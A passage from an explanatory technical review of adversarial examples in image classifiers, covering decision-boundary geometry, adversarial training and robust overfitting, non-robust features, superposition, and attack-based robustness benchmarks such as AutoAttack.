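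Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, because real boundaries are not flat. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1 per cent error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest misclassified point. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. They also plotted flat slices of the input space, each containing an image, an error caused by noise and an error found by PGD. In one slice, both errors lay in a single connected region with a nearly straight edge, which is more evidence against the idea that errors lie in isolated pockets.

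The formula is less accurate in several situations. It was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose boundary was farther away than its noise errors implied. Adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the boundary, while training on noise had more effect on the noise errors. The formula can also be far off for individual images. For one CIFAR-10 image, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, but PGD found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the noise errors in which the network chose a breed of poodle implied a distance of 0.246. PGD reached the poodle class at 0.189, but an untargeted attack made the network choose a lemur at 0.024. Counting noise errors for one class can therefore miss a much closer boundary with another.

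One version holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This guarantee applies to the noisy copies, which are typically 5.5 from the original CIFAR-10 image when σ is 0.1, so a network could be correct everywhere within a distance of 1 from the original and still make errors farther out.

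*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much noise an image tolerates as an alternative to measuring its distance to the boundary. An image's persistence is the highest noise level up to which at least a chosen share of its noisy copies, usually 70 per cent, keep the same label. If the boundary were flat, persistence at 70 per cent would be about 1.9 times the distance to it. A thin spike of misclassified points close to the image shortens the distance but hardly changes persistence, because random noise seldom hits the spike. On large MNIST and ImageNet networks, adversarial examples had much lower persistence than natural images. This is partly to be expected, because slight noise can push an image back across the boundary if the attack stopped just past it.

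Noisy images lie in the gaps off the manifold, and ordinary training sets contain hardly any of them. The errors that Ford and colleagues counted therefore occur in those gaps. But the relation between noise errors and distance does not explain why a network makes these errors, because a linear classifier that relied on faint predictive patterns would fit the formula exactly.

### How much of the input space a class fills

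Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start from uniform random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes that threshold. They then estimate the manifold's dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If the variances along independent directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it equals

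(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Equal variances in ten directions and zero variance in every other direction give 10. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give only 2, because most of the spread is in one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension divides each sample's distance to its second-closest neighbour by its distance to the closest. In d dimensions, this ratio exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half the points, but in ten dimensions this is true for only one point in 1,024. The estimate is the value of d that best fits the observed ratios.

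The 3,060 dimensions given earlier for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and the 10 for natural images of one class, are participation ratios. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the natural images. This method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, and its estimates for the networks were still rising at a million samples, so they are only lower bounds. The participation ratios for CIFAR-10 networks had levelled off, but the ratio for an ordinary ImageNet network had not, so its value of over 130,000 out of 150,528 is also a lower bound.

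The 3,060 needs careful interpretation because the sampling starts from noise. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The ordinary network's samples therefore spread out almost exactly as their starting points did, which suggests that the search barely had to move them. The same happened with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, when Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that it would match to a bedroom and to a string of random letters. Both regions had more than 135,000 dimensions, and the samples from both looked like noise. The high dimension may thus be another sign that every class lies close to almost any input, more than an independent explanation of why.

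In Salvatore and colleagues' ellipsoid model, mentioned earlier, the expected squared distance from a random input to a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional input space is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in expected square, so every direction that leads off the ellipsoid adds 1/6. Within the ellipsoid's own dimensions, the input is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the excess over R counts. In CIFAR-10's input space, the first term falls from about 509 when d is 20 to 2 when d is 3,060. The second term is less exact, since it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30, it gives about 11, while simulation gives about 50.

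Among the 18 CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared, the more robust ones had regions that were lower-dimensional and farther from random noise. The most robust networks still had participation ratios of about 250. It is unclear which way the causation runs, and the 0.9 threshold is stricter for robust networks. Ordinary networks often give correctly classified test images a probability of 0.95 or more, but robust ones give them only 0.6 to 0.7. For a robust network, the samples must therefore resemble the class more strongly than most real photographs do, which could by itself lower the measured dimension. One network had 43 per cent robust accuracy although its regions had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, depending on the class, so considerable robustness is possible without a low dimension.

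Ordinary networks give confident answers to noise images, which fits the view that training leaves their output unconstrained far from the data. But adversarial training adds only images very close to real ones, yet seems to change a network's answers to noise images very far from them. This suggests that training can affect a network's output in a gap without adding any points there.

### The dimpled manifold model

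Some measurements test a specific account of how the boundary gets so close to real images. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, picture the data manifold as a horizontal sheet in a box, with red and blue training points on it. According to the model, training produces a nearly horizontal decision boundary that runs along the sheet, rather than the vertical wall between the colours that one might expect. Shallow dimples take the boundary just below the red points and just above the blue ones, so a tiny vertical move changes a point's label.

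Training first moves the boundary close to the manifold, because corrections to misclassified points on either side push it inwards. Training then forms the dimples more slowly. A steep slope in the network's output perpendicular to the manifold makes the dimples easier to form, because a shallow one is then enough to give a point the right label with high confidence. The slope also places adversarial examples close to real images. On this account, the perturbations look like noise because they lead off the manifold rather than towards real images of the other class.

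Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in a small network trained on points along a line in a plane, and on points in a plane within a three-dimensional box. In the second case, every point had a height of 0.5 rather than zero, so each training step could change the vertical weights. Melamed and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, covers data on a flat surface through the origin, where training doesn't change the weights perpendicular to the surface. Some of the boundary's movement towards the plane may therefore depend on where the plane was placed.

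On a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated. This matches the model, but the distance was already small before training began. Shamir and colleagues attribute this small initial distance to the high dimension of the input.

They also compared attacks along the manifold with attacks off it. To estimate the manifold, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Changing these numbers slightly traces out a flat approximation of the manifold near each image. They restricted PGD to this surface or to directions perpendicular to it. The table shows the distances as multiples of the distance for an unrestricted attack. The "by chance" columns give the values for a flat boundary facing in a random direction, calculated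 from the dimensions alone.

| Images | Dimensions of the surface | Along the surface | Along it, by chance | Off the surface | Off it, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

Attacks work almost as well when they are barred from moving along the manifold, so these networks are clearly sensitive to off-manifold directions. But a boundary with no special relation to the manifold would give similar results. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the boundary was harder to reach along the manifold than chance predicts, and on MNIST it was much easier than chance predicts. The measurements support the claim that the boundary is close to real images in off-manifold directions, but not the claim that it runs parallel to the manifold.

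The estimated manifold is also crude. The reported reconstruction error for CIFAR-10 implies that a reconstructed image was about 0.55 from the original, and Shamir and colleagues separately give an average distance of 7.88. By either figure, the image was farther from the estimated manifold than from the decision boundary, which was about 0.3 away. The squiggle experiments of Kindermans and Staats are better evidence that most adversarial errors lie off the manifold, because the manifold was known and on-manifold attacks did little damage.

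Critics have questioned the model's geometry. Bell and colleagues argue that theories of this type depend on high curvature or sharp corners in the boundary. Shamir and colleagues describe the dimples as gentle, but they expect adversarial training to deepen them and force the boundary into sharper turns. Contrary to that expectation, Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training made the boundary flatter, though they measured curvature only at selected points, so sharp turns could exist elsewhere. Salvatore and colleagues object that adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, so leaving the manifold can't fully explain them. Shamir and colleagues leave open why perturbations transfer between networks with different designs and training sets.

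### Directions that separate the classes

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements in which the boundary is close along directions that help the network tell the classes apart, and far away along the others. This is nearly the opposite of what should happen if missing data brought the boundary close. The boundary would then be closest in directions along which the training data hardly vary.

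The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated two classes perfectly and the other 99 contained only random noise. A deep network was trained on 10,000 points, and its distance to the boundary was then measured with a version of DeepFool that could search only in chosen directions. The median distance was 2.5 along the useful direction and 12.4 when the attack could combine all the others. When the attack was restricted to three random directions among those 99, the distance was 102.

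The training points in this experiment varied in all 99 useless directions, so the network could learn from the data that this variation didn't matter. The experiment therefore does not test empty directions, such as those off a data manifold, where there is no variation to learn from.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues described each image as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth ones (low frequencies) to fine ones (high frequencies), and measured the distance to the decision boundary when only a small group of neighbouring frequencies could change. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was much closer in low frequencies than in high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were much more even. To find out whether the network's design caused this pattern, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the directions in which the boundary was close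 largely moved to the high frequencies along with the image content, so the pattern depended strongly on the data.

Their next experiment bears most directly on gaps. They removed the high frequencies from every CIFAR-10 training image, keeping only a quarter of the wave patterns, so the training images did not vary in 2,304 of the 3,072 input dimensions. Training on these images moved the boundary farther away in the high frequencies. If empty directions were enough to bring the boundary close, it should have stayed close there or moved closer. The boundary also moved away when they trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 first and then for a few more passes on the filtered images. The ordinary network's boundary had apparently been close in those directions because the network used fine patterns that predict the class, and it moved away once those patterns were gone.

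Networks trained on Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles, by contrast, became more vulnerable as the number of empty directions grew. The network designs may explain part of the difference. The circle experiments used fully connected networks, where the training data have no effect on the weights for inputs that are always zero. A convolutional network's shared filters respond to both smooth and fine patterns, so training on smooth images also changes its response to fine patterns.

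The attacks also differed. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested small groups of frequencies one at a time, whereas an unrestricted attack can combine thousands of small effects. In their artificial data, searching all 99 useless directions instead of three cut the distance to the boundary from 102 to 12.4. For the network trained on filtered images, the boundary could therefore be much closer when all 2,304 empty dimensions are searched together than when each group is searched separately.

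## Experiments that change the training data

Measuring a trained network's decision boundary shows where it lies, but not which property of the training data caused it to lie there. Changing the data tests this more directly. In adversarial training, an attack chooses points in the gaps near the training images, and the network trains on those points with the correct labels.

### Adversarial training

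Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

minimise over the weights: the sum over training images xᵢ of the maximum of loss(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over all δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack described earlier. The outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. In practice the two alternate:

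1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image, usually with about ten steps of PGD.
3. Hold the perturbed images fixed and change the weights to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.
4. Discard the perturbations and start again with the next batch.

In the earlier example of boundary tilting, the score is x₁ + c·x₂ and all real data lie on the horizontal axis, so ordinary training does not penalise a steep tilt. Adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.5 does penalise it, because an attack can lower the score of the point (1, 0) from 1 to 1 − 0.5√(1 + c²), which stays positive only if c is between −1.73 and 1.73.

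The example also shows why the attack has to run again after each change to the weights. If c is 100, the attack moves (1, 0) to about (1, −0.5). A classifier trained repeatedly on that same point could get it right by changing c to −100, but it would then misclassify (1, 0.5).

Running PGD on every batch takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. A faster version uses a single FGSM step, but it can fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a CIFAR-10 run in which accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45 to 0.5 per cent during one pass through the training data. The network still withstood the FGSM attack it was training on. Pan then interpolated linearly between a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, and the collapsed weights.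 Along this line, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5 per cent, while 69 to 77 per cent of the robustness disappeared. Adversarial training therefore constrains a network only at the points its attack reaches, and gaps can remain even within the allowed perturbation of a training image.

### Robustness on training and test images

Even with a strong attack, adversarial training corrects errors only within ε of the training images, and test images lie much farther away. Prach and Lampert measured how the L2 distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the CIFAR-10 training set grows. It shrank at the rate expected for data with about 28 dimensions, and they estimate that reducing it to about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. Their formula gives a distance of about 9 for the actual 50,000 images, while changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image by only 1.7. A network's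 robustness at test images therefore depends on how it generalises from the regions around training images.

Robustness generalises much less well than ordinary accuracy does. Prach and Lampert trained networks whose output can never change by more than their input, so a large enough lead of the top class's score over the runner-up's proves that no perturbation of a given size can change the answer. For L2 perturbations up to 0.14, one such network had provably robust answers on 93 per cent of training images but only 62 per cent of test images. A weak attack can't explain the difference, because the figures come from proofs, and insufficient network size can't explain it either, because the network fitted the training images robustly.

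With adversarial training, the gap in accuracy between training and test images grows if training continues too long. Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. The table shows accuracy on test images under PGD, at its peak during training and at the end. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

| Images | L-infinity budget | Best accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack at the end |
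|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Meanwhile, the loss on attacked training images kept falling. The training set didn't change between the peak and the end of training, so the width of its gaps can't explain the decline. As training continued, the network fitted the regions around the training images more closely but interpolated between them less well. Larger networks reached higher peaks, but they declined too.

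*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to the training labels, which the network memorises because they demand complete certainty about every image. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) attributes it to the training attack, and proves that adversarial training overfits at least as much as ordinary training on the same perturbed images would, because the network also adapts to the particular perturbations it meets in training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found less robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at the larger budgets it tested.

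The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to decide when to stop, and lost only 0.2 percentage points compared with stopping at the best moment. Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. Plain adversarial training reached 57.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 when stopped at its best moment, slightly more than the 56.6 per cent reported for TRADES, the variant described earlier.

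### What more data buys

Rice and colleagues also compared several ways of adding training points, using a smaller network whose best accuracy under attack was 53.3 per cent. One was mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. Each blend lies on the straight line between two training points, so mixup fills the gap between them, but it raised the best accuracy only to 53.7 per cent. Adding 500,000 new photographs, labelled by an ordinary classifier, raised it to 59.8 per cent. Mixup may fill the wrong gaps, because a blend of a dog and a truck doesn't look like a real photograph.

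Prach and Lampert trained their provably robust networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, keeping the total computation constant. Each doubling of the real data added about five percentage points of provable robust accuracy on test images, while adding computation alone helped much less. By their formula, a doubling brings the nearest training image only about 2.5 per cent closer to a test image. They suggest that this small change could explain the gain, since accuracy and distance both change roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training images. Their networks tended to be more robust on test images that had a similar training image, at least when similarity was measured by angle, but such images may just be more typical of their class and so easier to classify.

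Removing difficult images from the training data can apparently help a classifier even though it widens the gaps between training points, as in Wang and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) deleted the CIFAR-10 training images that ten small networks all misclassified throughout training. A network trained on the rest was more accurate under attack than one trained on the full set. As a control, they trained another network after deleting the same number of images at random. However, they attacked the networks only with FGSM, which may have missed many errors.

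Generated images make much larger training sets possible. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. They then fitted the test loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first term falls as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Images of lower quality raise both B and E.

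The formula suggested that earlier work had used too little data and networks that were too large. A network with less than a third as many weights as the previous best, using the same computation, was about one percentage point more accurate under AutoAttack. Their best network trained on 500 million images and reached 73.7 per cent under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 93.7 per cent without an attack. By Prach and Lampert's formula, even with 500 million images of perfect quality, the nearest one to a test image would be about 6 away, compared with 9 for the original training set. The added images therefore helped the network generalise across the space around test images without covering it.

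The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90 per cent, even with perfect images. To find out why, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. On average, they named the original class for about 64 per cent. If people also recognise every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set is 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted limit. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the perturbation had left no clear object or created a convincing picture of another class. Without those images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.5 per cent and the human estimate to 96.5 per cent.

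If the limit is real, most of the error that unlimited data can't remove comes from images whose label is no longer right. This would support the view that a shortage of data is a main obstacle to robustness, at least when training already includes perturbed images. But it may be impossible to make up the shortage just by scaling up training. By the formula, matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates more than eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run, which used a little over 10²¹ operations. The human figure is also uncertain, because there were few raters and the perturbations were designed to fool the network. Perturbations designed to fool people might have fooled them more often.

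### Training on images with the wrong labels

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence against gaps as a complete explanation. It defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image x. Each image has a class label y of +1 or −1, and f is scaled to have an average of zero. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker adds to each image the perturbation δ that makes y·f(x + δ) as small as the budget allows. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust: it predicts the class of ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse it.

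To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which every label looked wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and used PGD to find a small perturbation that made the network choose it. The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet.
3. They relabelled the perturbed image with the target class.
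4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unperturbed images with the correct labels.

In the first version, the target was a random class, so the visible object was almost unrelated to the label, and only the perturbation linked the image to it. In the second version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". This is a harder test, because a network that relied on the visible object would classify every cat in the test set as a deer and score zero.

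| Training set | Accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on unperturbed Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10 per cent. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in unperturbed photographs of deer, because accidental shapes of the boundary in empty space would have taught the new networks nothing about real deer. In the random version, the perturbations may also have made the visible content slightly more predictive of the target. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh that found such leakage could account for a little of the accuracy. In the second version, the visible content pointed to the wrong class, so leakage is a much less likely explanation.

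The perturbations came from a network trained on correct labels, so the new networks indirectly received some of what that network had learned. The main point still holds, because they could only receive it through the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing non-robust features from the data. They altered a randomly chosen training image until it produced the same response in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as a second image did. They then gave the altered image the second image's label. Patterns that did not affect this layer stayed as they were in the starting image, and because that image was chosen at random, they had no connection with the new label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

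| Training | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the rebuilt images moved the boundary away from test images, even though the new training set was no larger than the old one and contained no perturbed copies. The explanation based on predictive patterns predicts this result. The new network was still far less robust than the one used to rebuild the images, which had undergone adversarial training. The rebuilt images may therefore also contain some of what that earlier network learned from perturbed images.

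### Why perturbations transfer

Non-robust features could explain why perturbations designed for one network often fool others. These features are in the data, so separately trained networks are likely to learn similar ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on their second mislabelled training set, which was built with a ResNet. The designs that learned most from this set were also the ones that the ResNet's perturbations fooled most often after ordinary training.

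Gaps alone explain transfer less well. All networks trained on photographs share the same empty directions, but an empty direction doesn't determine which way a network's output slopes along it. In Melamed and colleagues' proof, that slope comes from random starting weights, so a perturbation that followed one network's slope would be nearly at right angles to another network's and should seldom transfer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) likewise concludes that the patterns behind adversarial examples can't be quirks of one training set.

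Some perturbations, however, don't contain such patterns. In a 2019 reply titled *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran deliberately constructed perturbations that did not transfer to other networks. Ilyas and colleagues report that a network trained on images with these perturbations did not become a good classifier. The boundary can therefore be close to an image in directions that carry no information about the classes, as it was in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's circles.

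Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They argue that Nakkiran's result also supports their account of transfer, since perturbations without shared patterns did not transfer and a new network learned nothing useful from them. The two experiments show that both kinds of perturbation exist, but not which kind an ordinary attack mostly finds. Still, the accuracies of networks trained on mislabelled images show that an ordinary attack's perturbations often contain predictive patterns.

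More recently, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tried to increase face-recognition networks' reliance on non-robust features by reversing the weight updates of adversarial training. They wanted to protect privacy, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct recognisable faces from a trained network. The method cut the rate of successful reconstructions from 84 to 6.5 per cent in one network and kept accuracy higher than rival defences did, but it made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Changing the training objective can thus bring the decision boundary closer without changing the images or the gaps between them. The link to non-robust features is less direct, because Torp and colleagues infer a network's reliance on them from its vulnerability.

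### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Many researchers think networks represent properties such as "has fur" as directions in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that its units output. They also call these properties features, but they mean something inside the network, whereas Ilyas and colleagues mean any function of the image. A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, their directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others. This arrangement is called superposition, and the unwanted changes are called interference.

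Interference does little harm when only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the attacker's budget allows a change of 0.05 to every feature. Changing the target feature directly raises its reading by 0.05, while changing the other 100 raises it by another 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, with overlaps between stored features in place of weights on pixels.

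*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that the vulnerability of small artificial networks more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, training networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When features were rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them in superposition and were generally more vulnerable. However, vulnerability dropped when features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the example they analysed, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

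Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, so for real images Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features, which should be harder if more features overlap. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained ImageNet networks more accurately than those of an ordinary one. PGD perturbations also activated 2.8 times as many features as unperturbed images in the last stage of the network. Both results fit the theory, but adversarial training may make activations easier to rebuild for other reasons.

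Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism more precisely. In their artificial task, each input counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. They could therefore recompute the true class after every attack. The network squeezes the inputs through a narrow layer before it chooses a class. If E is the matrix that maps the inputs to this layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads classes j and k, then the L2 perturbation that best favours k over j is proportional to

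Eᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 when six classes shared two dimensions and 0.92 when 90 classes shared 30. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts at every budget tested produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true class. A network without superposition can therefore be robust even when its training points leave gaps.

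Another possible explanation of transfer, from the same experiments, is that networks learn similar arrangements of classes. Networks trained on independent inputs arranged their classes differently, and perturbations transferred only 5 per cent of the time. When the data contained strong correlations between classes, networks with different starting weights learned almost identical arrangements, and perturbations transferred 98 per cent of the time.

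The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues used the last layer's weights to predict how an attack that changes a classification from truck to car should affect the scores of the other classes, then compared the predictions with the effects of actual PGD perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when a two-dimensional layer had to represent all ten classes, but this restriction also lowered accuracy on unperturbed images to 58.7 per cent. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3 per cent and the correlation was 0.16, so overlap between class directions explained little about the attacks.

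Strong L2 regularisation raised the correlation to 0.79 even without a narrow layer, because it made the network use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues therefore warn that regularisation may create vulnerability, whereas Tanay and Griffin, and Melamed and colleagues, recommend it as a remedy. But the correlation describes the form of the perturbations, not their size, so it doesn't show that the boundary moved closer to the data. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

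### Whether gaps and patterns are rivals

The success of adversarial training doesn't show whether gaps or predictive patterns explain adversarial examples, because the method acts on both. A perturbed photograph of a car, correctly labelled, fills some of the space beside the original. It also makes a faint pattern typical of ships a less reliable sign of a ship, because the pattern now occurs on a car. Adding unperturbed photographs doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because the faint patterns remain as predictive as before and the off-manifold gaps remain as empty.

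On CIFAR-10, the two explanations may largely describe the same directions. Prach and Lampert ordered the 3,072 directions of the input space by how much the training images vary along them, and trained networks on only some of these directions. The last column gives provable robust accuracy for L2 perturbations up to 0.14.

| Directions kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy of an ordinary network | Provable robust accuracy on test images |
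|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| The first 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| The first 16, and all but the first 512 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The images hardly vary in the last 2,560 directions, yet these contain enough information to classify 85 per cent of test images correctly. If pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the images typically vary by only about 0.04 along one of these directions. A typical L2 attack on an ordinary network moves an image by about 0.15. An attack of that size along one of these directions would exaggerate a real pattern to several times its usual strength and move the image to where there are hardly any training images.

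In this combined account, the pattern determines which way the network's output slopes, and the gap explains why training doesn't correct the slope farther from the training points. Similarly, in the superposition account, correlations in the data shape the overlaps between features, and the attack activates features in combinations that natural images don't produce.

The combined account also helps explain why training a robust classifier takes so much data. Such a classifier can't use the faint patterns, so it must learn from stronger ones that may be harder to generalise. In the last row of the table, the provably robust network was right on 65 per cent of training images but only 35 per cent of test images, although the faint directions alone were enough for an ordinary network to generalise well. Ilyas and colleagues make the same argument about Schmidt and colleagues' theorem. They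 say that discarding non-robust features leaves less information in each image, so a learner needs more images.

Each cause can still make a network vulnerable without the other. Gaps alone did so on the circle data, and a faint pattern could do so in a region full of training data if it predicted the class well enough there. None of these experiments measures how much each cause contributes to the vulnerability on photographs. The accuracies on mislabelled images don't show this either, because a network could learn a good deal about the classes even if only a minority of the perturbations contained useful patterns.

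## Benchmarks that measure robustness by attack

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so robust accuracy measured by attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network scored 73.7 per cent under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is at most 73.7 per cent.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. A program called a verifier computes limits on the logits that hold for every perturbation within the budget, and it certifies an image only if those limits guarantee that the correct class has the highest logit. If the limits are too loose, the verifier can't certify the image, even if it has no adversarial example. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report both bounds for CIFAR-10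 networks at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. A network trained to be easy to verify had a certified accuracy of 35.84 per cent and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 36.69 per cent, so its true robust accuracy lies in a range of less than one percentage point. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 41.99 per cent under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its time limit of 1,000 seconds.

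Making a network easy to verify reduces its accuracy. The certified network correctly classified only 53.7 per cent of unperturbed images (its clean accuracy), compared with 73.6 per cent for the adversarially trained one. The highest certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison was 40.39 per cent, while the best network under AutoAttack scores above 75 per cent. Most benchmarks therefore rely on attacks and are designed to make the upper bound on robust accuracy as tight as possible.

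### The four parts of AutoAttack

The evaluator must choose a step size for PGD, and a poor choice can make a network look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, which has nothing to tune. It runs two versions of PGD with an automatic step size (Auto-PGD), then FAB, then a random search called Square Attack. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed.

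Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget, long enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. At set checkpoints it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since.

After halving the step, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far. With 100 steps, the checkpoints at which the step can be halved come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search first covers the permitted region in long steps and refines the result later. At a budget of eight brightness levels, the first steps are 16 levels long. If only 14 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, the next steps are 8 levels long.

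One version of Auto-PGD follows the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. The other follows the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(logit of the correct class − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

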